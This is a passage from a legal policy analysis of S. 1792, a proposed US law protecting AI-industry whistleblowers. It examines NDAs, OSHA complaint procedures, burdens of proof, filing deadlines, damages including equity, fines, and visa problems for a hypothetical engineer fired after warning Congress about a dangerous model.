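Even an unenforceable NDA can keep people quiet. Gitau and colleagues object that section 3(c) helps only workers who know their rights and are willing to come forward. They argue that more workers stay silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that their contracts forbid them to speak.

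Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs discourage reports, explaining that employees may not realise a court wouldn't enforce them. GAO spoke to only six organisations, so the interviews don't show how many reports NDAs prevent. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices fraud and unfair competition, also told GAO that some people had refused to talk to them or limited their cooperation because of NDAs.

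Under S. 1792, a worwho reads her NDA and decides to keep quiet would have no grounds for a complaint, because nobody has retaliated against her. OSHA officials told GAO that the agency doesn't act directly against restrictive NDAs unless an employer uses them to retaliate.

Securities law goes further. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids "any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (quoted in Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*). The SEC can punish a company for the contract itself, even if no worker has lost a job.

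By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reports, by GAO's count. J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the largest penalty, $18 million, in January 2024. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the firm had asked clients who received more than $1,000 from it to sign confidential releases.

That case involved customers. Foot Locker's severance agreements are a closer parallel to OpenAI's release. In May 2026 the company agreed to pay $148,000 over agreements that purported to make departing staff give up SEC whistleblower awards. A fine of that size wouldn't worry a large AI company, but making it rewrite its contracts might still do some good.

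The SEC rule doesn't cover a warning about a dangerous model unless the warning also concerns a securities violation. Gitau and colleagues would therefore add a similar ban to S. 1792. An employer could not "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity, including by keeping an NDA that a worker could reasonably read as forbidding it. Labs would need to write clear exceptions into their contracts before anyone had a danger to report. This seems a small burden, since one paragraph would usually be enough.

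Enforcement is the harder problem because S. 1792 relies on complaints from workers who have suffered retaliation, whereas the SEC can bring its own cases. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine companies, but their draft penalty applies only to violations of section 3(a), the ban on retaliation. A lab could therefore leave a misleading NDA in place without risking a fine unless Congress put the new ban in that subsection or extended the penalty to cover it.

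## From complaint to court, and what a winning worker receives

If S. 1792 became law and a lab fired an engineer for warning a Senate committee about a dangerous model, she would have to complain to the Secretary of Labor before she could go to court. The Labor Department gives such cases to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws.

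### The complaint to OSHA

The bill borrows its procedure from AIR21, a 2000 law that protects aviation workers who report safety violations. According to the text on OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* page, a worker has 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint, so the engineer would have until 30 May. OSHA would then send her allegations and the substance of her evidence to the lab and to anyone else she named, such as the manager who fired her.

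The fired worker would need some initial evidence that her report contributed to the firing, because otherwise OSHA must dismiss the complaint without investigating. An angry email about her report would be enough, and being fired a week after making it might be too. The lab could reply in writing and present witness statements. OSHA would have 60 days from receiving the complaint to decide whether there was reasonable cause to believe her. If there was, it would issue a preliminary order giving her relief, including her job back.

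Either side could object to OSHA's decision within 30 days and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Department of Labor but decides the case independently of OSHA. If neither side did, the decision would become final and no court could review it.

After a hearing, the Secretary has 120 days to issue a final order, a task the department usually delegates to its Administrative Review Board. The loser can then appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. A worker who complains frivolously or in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

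### What each side has to prove

The engineer would have to show that, more likely than not, her report was a "contributing factor" in the firing, meaning that it played at least some part. She would then win unless the lab proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. To meet that standard, the lab would have to show that this was highly probable.

If the lab claims that it was already planning layoffs, a layoff list naming her and dated a month before her letter might well satisfy a judge. If it claims that she was difficult to work with, but it had tolerated this for two years and praised her work in January, it would probably lose.

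The leading case on these burdens is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended removing him from his position, and UBS fired him.

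The Court unanimously held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower doesn't have to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like animus. It is enough that the employer treated the worker worse because of the report. S. 1792 uses the same burdens of proof and bans discrimination in similar words, so the ruling would almost certainly apply to it. A manager who liked the engineer but fired her because her letter made the board nervous would still be breaking the law.

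Murray still lost his award. In February 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out his $903,300 verdict and a $1.77 million award for legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The Second Circuit thought this too loose, because jurors could have found for Murray on the ground that whistleblowing tends to get people fired, without deciding that it got him fired.

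Murray's lawyers counted eight appeals courts that use the looser definition (*Murray v. UBS Securities Petition*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, so the disagreement remains (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so most of the leading labs, has used the looser definition. An engineer in a lab's New York office might need better evidence than one in California. The difference wouldn't matter if she had an email linking her letter to the firing, but it might if all she had was suspicious timing. Murray argued that the ruling stops workers from relying on that kind of evidence, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

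This strengthens the case for a change that Gitau and colleagues propose. If an employer acted against a worker within 90 days of her report, a court would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. California already has such a rule in SB 497. A worker who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report to gain three months of protection. But the employer could still rebut the presumption with records of the poor work, and it already needs good records to meet the bill's clear and convincing standard.

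The proposed wording needs some repair, however. The presumption would apply to "any action prohibited under subsection (a)", but that subsection prohibits an action only if the employer took it because of the report. Under a literal reading, the worker would have to prove retaliation before a court could presume it. A judge would probably read the clause more sensibly, but changing the phrase to "any adverse action" would avoid the problem.

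### OSHA's record

OSHA often misses the 60-day deadline for investigations. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that pending whistleblower investigations were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, even after special teams had worked through many of the oldest cases. The average a year earlier was 187 days. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025, opened 3,352 cases and completed 3,245. Its whistleblower staff has shrunk from 145 in fiscal 2023 to 114 in fiscal 2026. Most of its cases concern workplace safety, so these averages are only a rough guide to how long an AI case would take.

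The figures on outcomes are older. In May 2026, OSHA's public data page still stopped at fiscal 2023. The Sarbanes-Oxley cases are probably the best comparison for AI, because they too tend to involve professionals with complicated complaints about large companies. Adding up OSHA's annual figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023 gives the following:

| Outcome of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints | Cases | Share |
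|---|---|---|
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| The parties settled | 156 | 19% |
| The worker took the case to court | 89 | 11% |
| The worker withdrew | 83 | 10% |
| OSHA found for the worker | 9 | 1% |

Some workers whose complaints OSHA dismissed may have won later, since they could ask for a hearing. But OSHA itself is unlikely to rule in the engineer's favor. If she gets anything at this stage, it will most likely be a settlement.

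The worker might not deal with OSHA at all. The budget proposes moving responsibility for 24 of the 25 whistleblower laws, all except the one on workplace safety, to a new Office of Civil Rights within the Department of Labor. S. 1792 names the Secretary of Labor, not OSHA, so either office could handle her complaint. The 24 laws produce about 30% of complaints, and a third of the whistleblower staff would move with them, which seems proportionate. But the new office would also take over other civil rights work, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* says a smaller office with a fraction of the money would inherit thousands of cases.

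### Going to court after 180 days

If the Secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the engineer could sue in federal district court, unless the engineer had delayed the case in bad faith. Lawyers call this the "kick-out". If she complained on 1 April, she could sue from late September. Very few contested cases would have a final decision by then, because reaching one usually takes an investigation, a hearing and an internal appeal.

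Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar rule. In *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the rule lets a worker start over in district court even after losing before a Labor Department judge. Under S. 1792, either side could demand a jury trial. Some labs might fear a public trial about their safety practices more than the damages.

But the engineer might face a harder test in court than at the Department of Labor. The U.S. Senate text applies the AIR21 burdens of proof to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor", but its clause on court actions doesn't mention them. Sarbanes-Oxley applies them in court in a separate sentence, which is why the judge in Murray's case explained them to the jury.

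Without those burdens, a court would have only the bill's ban on retaliation "because of" a report. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court read similar wording in civil rights law to mean that the worker must prove she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Suppose the lab fired the engineer over both her letter and a quarrel with her manager, and the evidence is evenly balanced on whether it would have fired her for the quarrel alone. She would win at the Department of Labor, where the lab must prove it would have, but lose in court, where she must prove it would not have.

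Her lawyer would argue that Congress can't have meant to penalise workers for the department's delays. The sponsors surely didn't want that, and Gitau and colleagues describe the contributing factor test as a strength of the bill without limiting it to cases before the department. But the lab would reply that Congress knew how to apply the burdens of proof in court, because a sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley does so. Adding the same sentence to this bill would settle the matter.

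### The 90-day trap

The bill's time limits for court actions look generous. A worker couldn't sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she learned, or should have learned, the important facts. She could never sue more than ten years after the retaliation. These limits come almost word for word from Dodd-Frank, which lets workers go straight to court.

Under S. 1792, the engineer has to complain to the Department of Labor before she can sue, and the AIR21 deadline for that complaint is 90 days. If she read about the six-year limit and called a lawyer in month five, she would probably have no case. The department can sometimes extend the deadline, for instance when an employer has hidden what it did, but she couldn't count on that. The long limits would help only someone who complained within 90 days and then waited years to sue.

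The word "or" is also a problem. Read literally, it lets either limit bar a lawsuit, so the ten-year limit would never matter because the six-year limit would always run out first. Gitau and colleagues assume that the later of the two deadlines governs, up to ten years, and courts' reluctance to treat a clause as useless supports that reading. The False Claims Act, a law on defrauding the government, uses the same three numbers but adds "whichever occurs last". S. 1792 should add the same phrase.

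If a lab secretly blacklisted a former engineer and she found out five years later, she would have one more year to sue under the literal reading and three under the generous one. Either way, she would first have to persuade the department to accept a complaint nearly five years late.

Congress could give workers longer to complain, as it did in 2010 when it raised the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline from 90 days to 180, or it could let them sue directly. Gitau and colleagues suggest direct lawsuits for outside evaluators when a Labor Department complaint doesn't suit their situation. Giving everyone that option would make sense of the six years and reduce OSHA's workload.

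### What she would win

The department or a court would order the same relief. The engineer would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, which could cover harm such as distress or a damaged reputation. The lab would also pay her litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable lawyers' fees. Legal bills can exceed the award, and Murray's came to almost twice his verdict.

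The bill also allows "any other appropriate remedy", which would let a court award the engineer front pay, meaning lost future earnings, instead of reinstatement. Courts often do this under other employment laws when a worker does not want to return to a team that no longer trusts her, or when the employer has closed the team.

A winning worker probably couldn't get punitive damages under the Act. Congress usually authorizes them expressly when it wants a whistleblower law to include them, as in the railway and trucking statutes, which allow up to $250,000.

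### Whether equity counts as back pay

Frontier labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, and the bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes it. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose the engineer earns that amount, half of it in equity, and is out of work for 18 months. She loses about $418,000 in cash and the same in equity. Before interest, fees and other damages, she would receive:

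| How a court treats the lost equity | Award |
|---|---|
| It doesn't count | about $836,000 |
| It counts once, as compensatory damages | about $1.25 million |
| It counts as back pay, so the award doubles it | about $1.67 million |

Her total loss is also about $836,000. If equity doesn't count, then, doubling her cash pay only restores what she lost.

The award would shrink quickly if she found another job, because courts normally subtract what a worker has earned elsewhere. If a rival lab hired her after three months at the same pay, double back pay would come to about $139,000 without equity and $279,000 with it. AI engineers tend to find work easily, so back pay would be small for many of them.

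The law on equity is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues think workers could probably recover vested equity that a company took from them, and could probably count unvested equity as back pay or damages. But they note that courts have called such losses speculative, and that in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options aren't "wages". The court was interpreting California's Labor Code, so its ruling shouldn't carry much weight on what back pay means in a federal whistleblower law. The objection that these losses are speculative is weaker for a listed company, whose shares have a market price, than for a start-up whose shares may end up worthless.

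Gitau and colleagues would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay. This seems clearly right, because the point of the remedy is to replace what the worker lost. Their argument that it would deter companies is less convincing. They say a $600,000 payout wouldn't trouble a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But a $1.67 million payout wouldn't trouble that company either.

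### Fines, prison and rewards

The bill contains no fines, criminal penalties or rewards. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. For a lab with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, thirty times the engineer's largest award in the table.

A fine that size would matter to a lab. However, the bill covers every employer that uses AI, so a supermarket chain with revenue of $100 billion could owe up to $1 billion because one store manager punished a worker for reporting a scheduling program. The Secretary could impose less, but Congress would be wise to list factors for setting the amount, such as how serious the reported danger was and whether senior executives took part.

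They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Federal law already allows up to ten years for retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. That law wouldn't help the engineer, who told a Senate committee about a danger that may not have been illegal.

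Fining the company seems a better first step than threatening managers with prison. Managers would take the threat of prison seriously, and prosecutors would have to prove intent. But the five-year penalty would apply to the reports that matter most in AI, and a manager with good reasons to fire a poor engineer might decide that doing so isn't worth the risk.

Rewards are a different kind of incentive. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. It bases these awards on the penalties it collects from companies. S. 1792 creates no penalties, so Congress would have to fund rewards another way.

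### Getting by until the decision

An engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country before the 180 days are up. Workers on H-1B visas generally have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. If the lab fires her on 1 March, her time runs out at the end of April, a month before OSHA's investigation is due to finish.

Gitau and colleagues would treat an employer's withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation if it was a response to a protected report. They would also let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending, if she made a credible showing that the retaliation had put her status at risk. The permission to stay is the more useful half. Employers generally have to tell the immigration authorities when they fire an H-1B worker, so the withdrawal often follows from the firing, and the bill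 already bans retaliatory firing. Some people would file weak complaints to gain time, though requiring a credible showing should screen out many of them. Politics may be a bigger obstacle, since adding immigration to a bipartisan bill could lose the bill votes.

Gitau and colleagues also want interim relief, so that a worker could keep her position while the case continues. S. 1792 would provide part of this, although they describe it as offering relief only to workers who have already won. The bill borrows AIR21's procedure. If OSHA finds reasonable cause, its preliminary order must include reinstatement, and the employer's objections don't suspend it. After such a finding, the lab would have to take the engineer back while it fought the case before a judge.

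In practice this might not help her much. The order comes only after an investigation, which can take many months, and OSHA rarely finds for the worker. The order may also be hard to enforce. AIR21 lets the Secretary or the worker sue to enforce an order "issued under paragraph (3)", which covers final orders, but preliminary orders come under paragraph (2). In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a divided Second Circuit refused to enforce a preliminary reinstatement order under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses AIR21's procedure.

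Gitau and colleagues propose copying a California rule under which the state's Labor Commissioner can ask a court for an injunction after finding reasonable cause. That would fix the enforcement problem but not the delay, because somebody would still have to investigate first. The federal Mine Act, which they mention as a precedent, is a better model. It gives a miner his job back during the case if the Secretary of Labor finds that his complaint isn't frivolous. OSHA could apply that test to the engineer's complaint within weeks.
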